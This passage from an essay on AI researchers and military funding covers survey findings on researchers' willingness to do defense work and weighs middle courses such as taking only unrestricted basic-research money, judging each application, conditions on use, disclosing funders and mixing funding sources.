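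When respondents explained in their own words why someone should do such work, about 65% mentioned doing good and 40% mentioned research opportunities or funding. The most common reason against it, given by 59%, was fear of doing harm. The Pentagon had adopted its ethical principles for AI shortly before the survey, but 67% of respondents knew nothing about them, and more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to do the work.

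People who had worked for an employer with DoD contracts were more positive than those who hadn't. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people who already disliked the military may have avoided such employers.

Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers the same questions. Their answers could easily differ, since many of them chose the field because they fear what powerful AI might do. The war in Ukraine, the American strikes on Iran and the dispute with Anthropic have also happened since 2020, and it isn't obvious which way those events would move opinion.

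### Middle courses

Many researchers accept some defense money and refuse the rest. One rule is to take only 6.1 (basic research) money that comes with no limits on publication. This keeps the results open to civilian researchers and critics, but it would have let a professor join DARPA's In the Moment program. Anyone who objects to automated battlefield decisions therefore also needs a rule about subject matter.

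A researcher can also judge each application separately. PAX's *Conflicted Intelligence* (2020), a report from a Dutch peace organization, argues that work with the military isn't necessarily a problem and lists navigation, refueling and automatic landing among the less controversial uses. But Kuipers was working on navigation when he learned about the cruise missiles. Because the same map can guide a supply truck or a warhead, a researcher who follows PAX's approach also has to consider who wants it.

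Conditions on use are also hard to keep. KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons only after researchers abroad had started a boycott. Google said in 2018 that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Academics backed the protest in an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*. By 2021 Google was pursuing a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. A professor has no shareholders, so she can keep her own promise more easily than a company can, but she can't control what others do with a method once she has published it.

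Disclosure takes very little effort. Horgan told his readers about the contractor's payment before he discussed the ethics of military funding, so they could discount his views if they wanted to. A laboratory could do more by listing every funder and amount on its website, since papers rarely give the amounts. Disclosure doesn't make a bad project better, but it would let students know who is paying before they join.

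Mixing funders protects a researcher's freedom to leave any one of them. If the Navy pays for one of her five doctoral students, she can refuse a change of topic and find money for that student elsewhere, but if it pays for four, she will probably accept the change. David Bau, for example, kept the same main question in his interpretability research while his funders changed. A professor who wants to take defense money and keep her own agenda should probably decide before she signs how much of that money she could afford to lose.
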